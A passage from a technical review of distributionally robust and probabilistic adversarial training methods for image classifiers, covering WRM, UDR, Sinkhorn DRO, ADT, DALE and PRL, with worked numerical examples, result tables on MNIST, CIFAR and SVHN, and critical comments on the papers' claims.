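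Ho-Nguyen and Wright's formula for the worst error rate is the same duality at order 1, with a loss of 1 for a misclassified image and 0 for any other. In the example with four images, the best penalty was 1/20 per unit of distance. Moving the last image the full distance of 20 therefore incurs a penalty of 1, which equals the attacker's gain, so the optimal attack can split it.

For training, Sinha and colleagues fix γ and choose the parameters that minimise $\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(x,y)]$. This is equivalent to training against an attacker who has no budget δ and may pick any distribution, but incurs a penalty of γ times that distribution's squared Wasserstein distance from the data.

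### Two inputs and a price of 1

Suppose a dataset has two inputs whose losses rise linearly, with slopes of 2 and 6, and γ is 1. Moving the first input by a distance $m$ raises its loss by $2m$ and incurs a penalty of $m^2$, so the attacker's net gain, $2m-m^2$, is largest at $m=1$. For the second input, the net gain is $6m-m^2$, which is largest at $m=3$. The squared distances average 5, so the attacker has used a budget of √5, or about 2.24.

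The average loss rises by 10. By the duality formula, no order-2 attacker with this budget could do better, because $\gamma\delta^2$ is 5 and the net gains of 1 and 9 average 5, which gives a bound of 10. A pointwise attacker with the same budget would move both inputs by 2.24 and raise the average loss by only 8.9. In general, an input with slope $g$ moves by $g/(2\gamma)$, so the moves are proportional to the slopes, as in the first-order formula for order 2.

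The budget of √5 follows from the penalty coefficient and the slopes; the trainer didn't set it directly. To get a budget of 0.5, the trainer would have to set the coefficient to about 4.5. That is easy to calculate here because the slopes are known and constant, but a network's slopes are unknown in advance and change during training. If training halves the slopes to 1 and 3, the same coefficient of 1 produces moves of 0.5 and 1.5, and the budget also halves. With a fixed coefficient, the simulated attacker therefore tends to get weaker as the network becomes more robust, by an amount that is hard to predict.

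The main practical objection to the method, raised in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), is that a fixed penalty weight may be optimal for some budget but isn't guaranteed to be even close to optimal for the budget the user wants. Sinha and colleagues measure the budget after training, by averaging the squared distances that the images moved. That is enough for a fair comparison with other methods and for a robustness certificate. However, a user who needs protection at a particular budget has to train several networks with different penalty weights and see which comes closest.

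### The training algorithm

The method, known as WRM (Wasserstein risk minimisation), repeats three steps:

1. Draw an image, or a small batch, from the training set.
2. Starting from the original image, take gradient steps that raise $J(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2$. Each step pushes the image towards a higher loss and pulls it back towards its original position, and the pull grows with the distance. Sinha and colleagues use 15 steps.
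3. Hold the altered image fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on it.

PGD training differs mainly in the second step, where it projects the altered image back into the allowed set instead of using a penalty to pull it toward the original. The third step can ignore the penalty, which does not depend on the parameters. It can also ignore the slight shift in the worst altered image when the parameters change, because a small shift near a maximum hardly changes the value being maximized.

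The second step is easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty weight γ is large. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most some number $L$ per unit of distance, so its second derivative along any straight line is at most $L$. The penalty has a second derivative of 2γ in every direction, so if 2γ is greater than $L$, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere. It then has a single peak, which gradient steps of a suitable size approach quickly from any starting point. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ $L$ because they allow transport costs with half this curvature.) If γ is smaller, there may be several peaks, and the 15 steps may climb a minor one, which makes training underestimate the worst case.

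PGD training has no such safeguard, because the loss alone can have many peaks within the allowed set. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for deep networks built from ReLUs, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so there is no finite $L$, and no penalty is large enough to guarantee a single peak. Sinha and colleagues therefore use ELUs, similar units with a smooth bend in place of the corner.

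With smooth units and a large enough penalty on moving inputs, training converges at the same rate as ordinary training. After $T$ updates, the average squared gradient of the training objective is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, plus an error that depends on how accurately the penalised search finds its maximum. In practice, WRM takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. In 2018, Volpi and colleagues adapted the same search to create extra training images that prepare a model for unfamiliar kinds of data.

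### Experiments with digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues first trained a tiny network on points in a plane, where the class depends on whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. They left a gap between the classes, and about 70% of the points were inside. The most damaging attack pushes these inner points outwards, so a robust network should place its decision boundary far out in the gap. WRM placed it further out than ordinary training or one-step gradient training. The boundary was evenly round with ELUs but remained lopsided with ReLUs.

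Their main test used a small convolutional network on MNIST. They set γ to about 0.37, a value at which the second step had a single peak for 98% of the training images. For comparison, they trained networks with one-step, iterated and PGD attacks, giving each the budget that WRM had ended up using. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on clean images. The WRM network made the fewest errors under PGD attacks of increasing size, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes.

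The ℓ∞ result is less impressive than it sounds because the rival networks had also been trained against ℓ2 attacks. Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with rivals trained against ℓ∞ attacks. WRM matched them when all methods used a small training budget. With a larger budget, it did better on unchanged images and under small attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially ℓ∞ ones.

The gains were clearest in a control problem, in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. During training, the robust version replaced each new position of the pole with a slightly worse one, again with a penalty for the distance between the two. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics, making the pole twice as heavy or half as long, or gravity five times as strong. The table gives the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart strayed too far, over 1,000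 trials of at most 400 steps each.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both programs reached the maximum with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The gains in the harder environments are large, and they fit the distributional view well, since nobody designed the new physics to defeat this particular program. But Sinha and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training, leaving out gradient-based methods because they saw no way to give them a matching budget.

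### Whether the theory covers realistic budgets

The guarantees require a high penalty on moving inputs, so they apply only to small perturbations, as Sinha and colleagues concede. When they halved the penalty on MNIST, the objective in the second step no longer had a single peak for over 10% of the training images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. For large perturbations, they call their method "another heuristic".

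They reply that the alternatives have no guarantee for large budgets either, and that resistance to large ℓ∞ changes has limited value because such changes can make an image unrecognisable to people. This is reasonable for digits buried in noise, but it does not help with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is faint but may already be too large for the theory to cover.

The method's results at that budget are mixed. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) tested WRM on CIFAR-10 with six different penalties for moving an input. They used a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network much larger than the one Sinha and colleagues used, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 test images.

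| Price γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.25 | 79.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| 0.05 | 65.0% | 43.4% |

PGD training gave the same network 86.4% clean and 42.5% robust accuracy. WRM can exceed that robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is then at least 7 points lower. TRADES reached 80.8% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, beating WRM on both at any penalty γ of 0.25 or below. Part of the gap may come from the norm, because WRM training used ℓ2 changes, while PGD and TRADES used the ℓ∞ changes that AutoAttack makes. Still, Bui and colleagues are a little harsh when they write that WRM did not reach reasonable performance, because their main comparison uses γ = 0.5, and lower values gave higher robust accuracy.

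On MNIST, they tested a much larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. WRM kept 4.5% accuracy, while PGD training kept 88.9%. They reproduced the original MNIST results with the original small network, but found WRM much less effective on larger networks. They also note that Staib and Jegelka found both WRM and their own shared-budget training less robust than PGD training on MNIST.

### One framework for PGD training, TRADES and MART

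WRM generalises only PGD training. Bui and colleagues extended the idea to methods whose loss compares the altered image with the original. They give the attacker two copies of each image and set an infinite penalty for changing the second copy or the label, so the loss can depend on the altered image $x'$, the original $x$ and the label $y$. For PGD training, the loss is the cross-entropy on the original image plus β times the cross-entropy on the altered one. For TRADES, it is the usual TRADES loss, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ) as the penalty term.

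The framework also covers MART, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. MART multiplies the TRADES penalty by $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the original image, so training concentrates on images that the network is less likely to classify correctly. It also adds to the cross-entropy a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. To fit MART into the framework, Bui and colleagues slightly changed how it searches for altered images.

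The other ingredient is a new transport cost, which equals the ordinary distance up to the budget and is infinite beyond it:

$$\tilde c(x,x')=\begin{cases}\|x'-x\| & \text{if } \|x'-x\|\le\delta,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With this cost function, any finite cost is at most δ, so requiring the distributional attacker to keep the average cost at or below δ has no effect. The optimal weight on the cost shrinks towards zero, and the attacker moves each image to the worst point within δ. The distributional versions of PGD training, TRADES and MART are therefore the same as the ordinary ones.

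Bui and colleagues correctly conclude that their framework is more expressive than the standard methods, but only experiments can show whether a network trained with a different cost will be more robust.

#### The softened ball

To get a method that differs from the standard ones, Bui and colleagues replace the infinite cost beyond the budget with a steep one. The cost of a move of length $d$ greater than δ becomes

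$$\delta+\frac{d-\delta}{\tau},$$

where τ controls the steepness. For CIFAR-10, the setting they recommend is τ = 4/255, so each unit of distance beyond the budget costs about 64 times as much as a unit within it. With a budget of 8/255, an image that moves by 9/255 costs about as much as nine images that move by the full 8/255. The attacker can therefore exceed the usual limit, but only for images where a little extra distance does a lot of damage.

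In training, the program starts from a random point within δ of the original image. It takes a step along the sign of the loss gradient, as PGD does, then moves the image part of the way back, by an amount proportional to the price. It never projects the image into a fixed set. Once it has altered a batch, it updates the price:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\alpha_\gamma\Big(\delta-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat c(x_i',x_i)\Big).$$

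Here $\hat c$ is the softened cost, $N$ the number of images in the batch and $\alpha_\gamma$ a small step size. The penalty for moving images rises when the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below, which lets the next images move further. Finally, the program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

Learning the penalty answers the main practical objection to WRM in principle, because the user now chooses the budget and the penalty adapts. The duality result shows that if the program finds the true maximum for each image, a fixed penalty already shares the budget in the best possible way, whatever that budget turns out to be. Learning the penalty changes how much the attacker can use in total. This casts doubt on Bui and colleagues' claim that a learned penalty also has the advantage of using global information, while a fixed one uses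 only local information about each image.

It is also unclear how much the learned penalty weight affects training in practice. Bui and colleagues report that it drifts to zero regardless of its starting value, because the average distance between the altered images and the originals stays below the budget. At zero, the penalty no longer pulls the altered images back toward the originals. Yet at the end of training on CIFAR-10, the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.034, above the budget of 0.031, and no pixel value changed by more than 1.1 times the budget. Under the update rule, an average above the budget should increase the weight. The implementation also departs from the stated objective on CIFAR-10, where it uses an ℓ2 cost to pull images back and an ℓ∞ cost to update the weight.

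The softened ball itself seems to help, beyond the effect of a larger training budget. Because it lets images move slightly too far, Bui and colleagues tested whether PGD training with a larger hard limit would improve as much. Standard PGD training had 46.0% accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255. A hard limit of 0.034 raised this to 46.7%, and a limit of 0.037 reduced it to 44.9%, while the softened version reached 48.9%.

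### Gains under AutoAttack

Bui and colleagues call their versions UDR, for unified distributional robustness. The table gives each base method's accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, followed by that of its UDR version. The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, about a third of the usual 8/255.

| Base method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
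| PGD training | 88.9% → 90.0% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 90.9% → 92.2% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| MART | 90.6% → 92.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

UDR does better in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. The paper's text reports a gain over PGD training of more than 3 points against every attack on both CIFAR datasets, but its results show a gain of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. With UDR, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays the same for PGD training, rises by 3.6 points for TRADES and falls by 1.8 for MART.

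With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. A test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a larger network, WRN-34-10, is more informative. UDR raised accuracy from 52.12% to 52.98% for PGD training, from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES, and from 53.91% to 54.40% for adversarial weight perturbation, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The gains are consistent but all below one point, and the tables don't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

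Much larger differences appear under attacks stronger than those used in training. On MNIST, networks trained at a budget of 0.3 and attacked by PGD at 0.375 had 6.8% accuracy with PGD training and 79.2% with its UDR version. For TRADES, the figures were 5.8% and 95.1%. These results come from PGD alone, not AutoAttack, and the UDR networks may have trained on changes larger than 0.3 because of the softened ball. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was much smaller, averaging 3.1 points for PGD training and MART and 1.6 for TRADES over six budgets from 8/255 to 20/255.

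The CIFAR-100 results are a similar reason for caution about the smaller budget in the table. When Bui and colleagues trained and attacked CIFAR-100 models at 8/255, again with PGD, UDR still improved PGD training by 3.7 points, but TRADES by only 0.5 and MART by 0.3.

### Reweighting and smoothing the attack

Later work has kept the price and changed what the attacker may do. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, analyse an attacker who can both move images and make some of them count more than others. In one version, the worst expected loss is

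$$\min_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma r+\gamma\log\mathbf{E}_P\big[\exp(\varphi_\gamma(x,y)/\gamma)\big]\Big\},$$

where $r$ is the combined budget for moving and reweighting, and $\varphi_\gamma$ is again the attacker's best net gain on an image, for whatever transport cost applies. Images with a high net gain dominate the average because of the exponential. For the two inputs with slopes 2 and 6 and a price of 1, the net gains are 1 and 9, so the second input gets $e^8$, or almost 3,000, times the weight of the first. WRM would weight them equally.

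According to Birrell and Shen, adding such reweighting to the softened cost outperformed PGD training, TRADES, MART and UDR in earlier experiments. Their own contribution is to prove finite-sample guarantees for the reweighted problem and for softened costs, which earlier guarantees did not cover.

Sinkhorn DRO instead smooths the attack. It adds to the transport cost an entropy term, with a strength written η here, that penalises the attacker for sending an image to a single point. The worst attack then turns each image into a cloud of altered images, with a density proportional to

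$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{J(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2}{\gamma\eta}\Big).$$

The cloud is densest where the attacker's net gain is highest. For the two inputs above, the moves of 1 and 3 become bell curves centred at those values, each with variance η/2. As η approaches zero, each cloud shrinks to a single point and the method becomes WRM.

The advantage for deep networks is that training can estimate an average over random samples instead of finding a maximum. The problem is then well defined without a smooth loss or a high penalty for moving inputs. Sampling may be difficult, though, because an image has thousands of pixel values and few random changes to them come close to the most harmful one.

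The deep-network experiments in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) train a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same filter sizes as in Sinha and colleagues' MNIST test. With a penalty of 20 for moving inputs and an entropy strength of 0.1, the altered images reportedly show more meaningful changes to the originals. These images illustrate the attack but do not measure the network's robustness.

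*Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports accuracy under attack for logistic regression, a linear classifier, on CIFAR-10. Sinkhorn training performed about as well as ordinary training on clean images and better under FGSM and PGD attacks. It also beat DRO based on f-divergences, but that is a weak baseline because an f-divergence only allows the attacker to reweight existing images, so the classifier never trains on altered ones.

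## Training against a learned distribution of perturbations for each input

Sinkhorn DRO replaces each image with a distribution of altered images, whose shape depends on a penalty for distance. Adversarial distributional training (ADT) also uses a distribution, but every altered image stays within the pointwise budget, and the attacker chooses only how likely each permitted perturbation is. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) proposed ADT in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* because a network trained on the output of one attack may resist few others. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a network trained on FGSM images had 79.86% accuracy under FGSM but 0.12% under 20-step PGD. Another defence, feature scattering, had 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 37.45% under an attack on the network's internal features.

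### Why the distribution needs an entropy term

Write $u$ for a perturbation and $Q_i$ for a distribution over the permitted perturbations of image $x_i$. ADT solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{Q_i}\Big\{\mathbf{E}_{u\sim Q_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+u),y_i)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal H(Q_i)\Big\}.$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(Q_i)$, the average of $-\log Q_i(u)$, is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its weight.

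Suppose an attacker can choose among three perturbations of an image, with losses of 1, 2 and 3. The average loss reaches its maximum of 3 only when the attacker always chooses the third perturbation. Without the entropy term, the best distribution is therefore a single point, and ADT becomes ordinary adversarial training. With the term weighted by λ, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(loss/λ). For λ = 1 they are 9%, 24% and 67%, and the average loss is 2.58.

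Without its entropy term, ADT is the same problem as DRO with an order-infinity Wasserstein distance, because an attacker limited by that distance can also spread an image's probability mass over any points within δ. Dong and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they call ADT essentially different from DRO because it looks for a distribution around each input and does not change the data distribution. Bai and colleagues describe the difference better when they contrast ADT's entropic regularisation with their own use of Wasserstein distances.

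Training alternates between updating the attack and updating the network, as in ordinary adversarial training. Here, gradient ascent updates each image's distribution of perturbations, and the network trains on samples from it. Dong and colleagues prove that the distributions can be treated as constants when updating the network, provided their densities are bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast.

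### Three ways to represent the distribution

The explicit version gives every colour value its own mean μ and spread σ, and computes the perturbation as

$$u=\delta\tanh(\mu+\sigma\xi),$$

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so no perturbation exceeds the budget. With δ = 8/255, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, a colour value typically moves by between 3.7/255 and 7.2/255. Because the noise enters through a smooth formula, the program can compute how the loss changes with μ and σ and adjust both.

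Each image needs its own search, with seven steps and five samples per step. An epoch therefore takes nearly five times as long as with seven-step PGD training.

The amortised version trains a second network, the generator, to output μ and σ directly instead of searching for them separately for each image. The generator takes an image and two loss gradients, one at the original image and one at its FGSM version. It trains at the same time as the classifier, with one sampled perturbation per image. This is nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

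The implicit version also uses a generator, but feeds it 64 random numbers along with the image and takes its output as the perturbation. The distribution can then have almost any shape, but it has no formula for its density, so the program cannot compute its entropy. Instead, the program maximises a lower bound on the entropy, using another network that predicts the random numbers from the perturbation. If the predictions are accurate, different random numbers must produce different perturbations. Dong and colleagues could not prove that the implicit distributions meet the conditions of their theorem.

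### Results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

The main tests used a WRN-28-10 network on both CIFAR datasets and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, PGD with momentum, PGD on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, and the feature attack. The robust accuracies below count an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for SVHN.

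| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% | 61.45% | 24.49% | 95.07% | 73.38% |
| ADT, explicit | 86.89% | 50.56% | 62.70% | 27.13% | 95.70% | 75.55% |
| ADT, amortised | 87.82% | 50.04% | 62.84% | 26.87% | 95.67% | 75.00% |
| ADT, implicit | 88.00% | 49.81% | 64.07% | 26.80% | 95.62% | 74.13% |

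ADT improves robust accuracy by 0.8 to 2.6 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The implicit distributions are more flexible but don't improve robustness further. ADT also works with the TRADES loss. With a larger network and β = 6, the explicit version raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.64% to 54.21%.

ADT's gain is smaller against a better baseline. Dong and colleagues also compared ADT with a PGD-trained network that used early stopping and a carefully chosen weight decay, and gave their own networks the same settings. Under 100-step PGD, the baseline had 54.20% accuracy, compared with 55.01% for explicit ADT, 54.58% for amortised ADT and 54.43% for implicit ADT. In the main tests, explicit ADT led by 2.3 points under the same attack. With 10,000 test images, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the gains for amortised and implicit ADT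 over the better baseline could easily be due to chance.

Dong and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which was published the same year, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run it on their networks. One of their baselines gives a rough idea of how much lower accuracy would likely be under AutoAttack. The network released by Madry and colleagues had 44.89% accuracy under Dong and colleagues' combined attacks, while RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same network. A similar drop would leave explicit ADT at just under 50% on CIFAR-10. The drop could be larger if ADT makes gradients less informative, but there was no sign of this in tests with an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Under the strongest setting of that attack, accuracy was 56.27% for explicit ADT and 54.37% for PGD training, both higher than under any of the multi-step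 attacks that use true gradients.

### Whether variety helps against unseen attacks

The argument for ADT is that training on many different perturbations prepares a network for unseen attacks, while training on one strong perturbation prepares it mainly for the attack that produced it. Dong and colleagues use "unseen attacks" to mean other algorithms with the same ℓ∞ budget, not other norms or larger perturbations.

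ADT's perturbations are more varied than PGD's. On an ordinarily trained network, perturbations sampled from the explicit distribution were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.95 apart, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. The two attacks are about equally strong against the PGD-trained network, whose accuracy fell to 49.97% under the explicit distribution and 50.03% under 20-step PGD.

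ADT networks mostly lose more accuracy than PGD-trained ones between 20-step PGD and the worst case over all the attacks, which suggests that the benefit of this variety is not mainly against unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 1.8 points for PGD training and 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5 for explicit, amortised and implicit ADT. On CIFAR-100 it is 1.2 points for PGD training and 1.8 to 2.6 for ADT, and on SVHN it is 0.8 for PGD training and 1.1 to 1.5 for ADT. The comparison should, if anything, favour ADT, because PGD training uses the same kind of attack as the 20-step PGD test.

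ADT therefore seems to make networks somewhat more robust in general, without improving how well that robustness carries over to other attacks. The collapses that motivated the method happened to networks trained with FGSM and feature scattering. Robustness from PGD training already carries over well to other attacks within its perturbation budget.

There is better evidence that variety contributes to the general gain. Dong and colleagues found that increasing the entropy weight in amortised ADT usually improved robustness, but too much weight reduced it. They also compared ADT with L2L, a method by Chen and colleagues in which a generator produces a single perturbation per image. With the same classifier and generator, L2L had 48.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD and amortised ADT had 51.95%. However, Dong and colleagues could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' reported results, and their L2L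 network was weaker than their PGD-trained one.

Extra computation could also explain explicit ADT's gain, because explicit ADT evaluates 35 gradients per image while PGD training evaluates seven. Dong and colleagues did not try a fairer baseline that trains on PGD attacks from five random starting points. But extra computation cannot explain amortised ADT's gain, because amortised ADT uses less computation than PGD training and is almost as robust as explicit ADT.

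### Sampling perturbations in proportion to their loss

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, arrive at a distribution of perturbations from another direction. They look for the most robust network whose clean loss is no higher than a chosen limit $c$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbf{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\delta}L(f_\theta(x+u),y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbf{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c.$$

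To remove the inner maximum, they give each image an upper bound on its loss and require the loss under every permitted perturbation to stay at or below it. There are infinitely many such requirements, which makes the problem semi-infinite. Duality attaches a weight to each one, much as it attached a price to the budget in WRM. The weights for one image add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over its perturbations. In the main case that they analyse, its density is

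$$Q(u)=\frac{\max\big(0,\;L(f_\theta(x+u),y)-a\big)}{Z},$$

where $a$ is a threshold and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For three equally large groups of perturbations with losses of 1, 2 and 3, a threshold of 1.5 gives them probabilities of 0%, 25% and 75%. A threshold of 0 gives 17%, 33% and 50%.

Robey and colleagues present training on this distribution as equivalent to adversarial training, with no need to find the worst perturbation. Strictly, this holds only in the limit as the threshold approaches the maximum loss. The average loss is 2.33 with a threshold of 0 and 2.75 with a threshold of 1.5, while the true maximum is 3. In that limit, the distribution shrinks to the worst perturbations, which is the collapse that the entropy term prevents in ADT.

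Their algorithm, DALE (dual adversarial learning), uses a threshold of 0, which they acknowledge makes the distribution too smooth. It samples perturbations with a Langevin method, which combines gradient steps with random noise:

$$u\leftarrow\mathrm{proj}_\delta\Big(u+\alpha\nabla_u\log L(f_\theta(x+u),y)+\sqrt{2\alpha T}\,\xi\Big).$$

Here ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution and $T$ sets its strength. Without the noise, and with the sign of the gradient in place of the gradient, this update is the same as PGD's. Each step needs one gradient, so sampling should take about as long as a PGD attack with the same number of steps. DALE trains on one sample per image at each update, so any variety in an image's perturbations comes from drawing new samples at later updates. PGD with random starting points also produces some variety across updates.

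After each round, DALE raises the weight on the clean loss if that loss is above $c$ and lowers the weight if the loss is below $c$. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, $c$ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
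| DALE, $c$ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, $c$ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed weight of 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

DALE balances clean and robust accuracy better than the other methods, but it is doubtful that the changing weight is responsible. Robey and colleagues say that strong robustness depends on changing the weight, yet a fixed weight of 0.1 beats DALE with $c$ = 0.5 on both measures. Of the fixed weights they tried, 0.1 was the lowest and gave the highest robust accuracy, so a lower one might have matched DALE's other settings too.

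They attacked the networks only with FGSM and PGD, which gives little evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. DALE's lead of about two points over MART is also small enough that testing with AutoAttack could change it. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) still describes DALE as improving on the state of the art in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a later chapter, he argues that adversarial training should be a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker's objective is not the exact opposite of the trainer's.

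Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) had already combined the two ideas in ATENT, the method they introduced in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*. ATENT samples altered images from a distribution that favours high-loss points close to the original, and adds an entropy term. They report robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that is competitive with or better than that of other methods.

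### Robustness to most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness measures how often a random perturbation causes an error, rather than whether the worst one does. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets a tolerance ρ and counts an image as robust if at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations within the budget cause an error. With ρ = 0.01, the network must be right on at least 99% of them.

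Training for this directly would mean lowering the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceed, which is hard to optimise. Their method, PRL, lowers the average loss over the worst share ρ instead. This average is known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it equals

$$\min_a\Big\{a+\frac1\rho\,\mathbf{E}_u\big[\max(0,\,L(f_\theta(x+u),y)-a)\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose ten random perturbations of an image give losses of 0.1 eight times, 1 once and 3 once. The average loss is 0.48 and the worst is 3. For ρ = 0.2, the CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses, which is 2. PRL draws random perturbations, adjusts $a$ in a few steps, and then changes the network to lower the losses above $a$. It never computes a gradient with respect to the image, and Robey and colleagues say that PRL requires considerably less computation than adversarial training.

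Their CIFAR-10 results show how different the two kinds of robustness are. The last column is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Right on 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
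| PRL | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

PRL leads the last column by 5.7 points (slightly less than the six the paper claims) and keeps almost all of its clean accuracy. However, it is no more robust to PGD than an ordinary network. A smaller ρ improves accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy.

Random changes are much easier to withstand because they mostly cancel out. In the earlier example of a weighted-sum classifier, an attacker could raise the wrong class's score by about 9. If each colour value instead moves by a random amount, up to 0.03 either way, the score typically moves by about 0.1. Only 1% of random changes raise it by 0.22 or more.

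Robey and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers and two classes with Gaussian data. For any ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistic robustness and the best ordinary accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not vanish. They take this as evidence that adversarial training is too conservative. That is reasonable if the perturbations are random, but an attacker will look for the rare ones that the tolerance excludes.

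Adversarial training may also be the better way to resist random perturbations. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to both adversarial and random perturbations more than methods designed for random perturbations did, with little or no extra overhead. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance. A hybrid method, which trains on adversarial examples surrounded by the largest region of other misclassified inputs, combined both sets of advantages but took longer to train.

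Much of PRL's lead in the table comes from clean accuracy, so it conflicts less with this result than it seems to. PGD training's score under random changes is 98% of its clean accuracy, compared with 94% for PRL and 84% for ordinary training. Which method looks best therefore depends on whether the measure counts images that the network gets wrong even without changes.

It also depends on the distribution of perturbations, which the tester has to choose. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, from 2025, proposes a conservative risk estimate for when that distribution is unknown.

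*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) aims to improve probabilistic robustness by training on adversarial examples but giving less weight to the most extreme ones. With a scaling constant of 1, two samples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%. ADT and DALE instead favour high losses.

They derive the weights from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which they write in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. One is Gaussian noise around the image, and the other gives more probability to points with a higher loss. When the terms of the bound are written out, most of them cancel, and it becomes

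$$\Pr(\text{correct})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{average loss under the noise}}{\text{lowest loss of any misclassified input}}.$$

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity, such as cross-entropy loss, can be large. A misclassified input has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class gets a probability of at most one half. If the average loss under the noise is 0.07, the network must therefore classify at least about 90% of noisy copies correctly.

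Maximising the divergence-based part of the bound is thus the same as minimising the average loss under Gaussian noise, which ordinary training on noisy images already does. With enough samples, the weights exactly cancel the method's bias towards drawing high-loss examples. In practice the method has only a batch of adversarial examples, so it probably falls between noise training and adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that the same weights also do so for PGD training.

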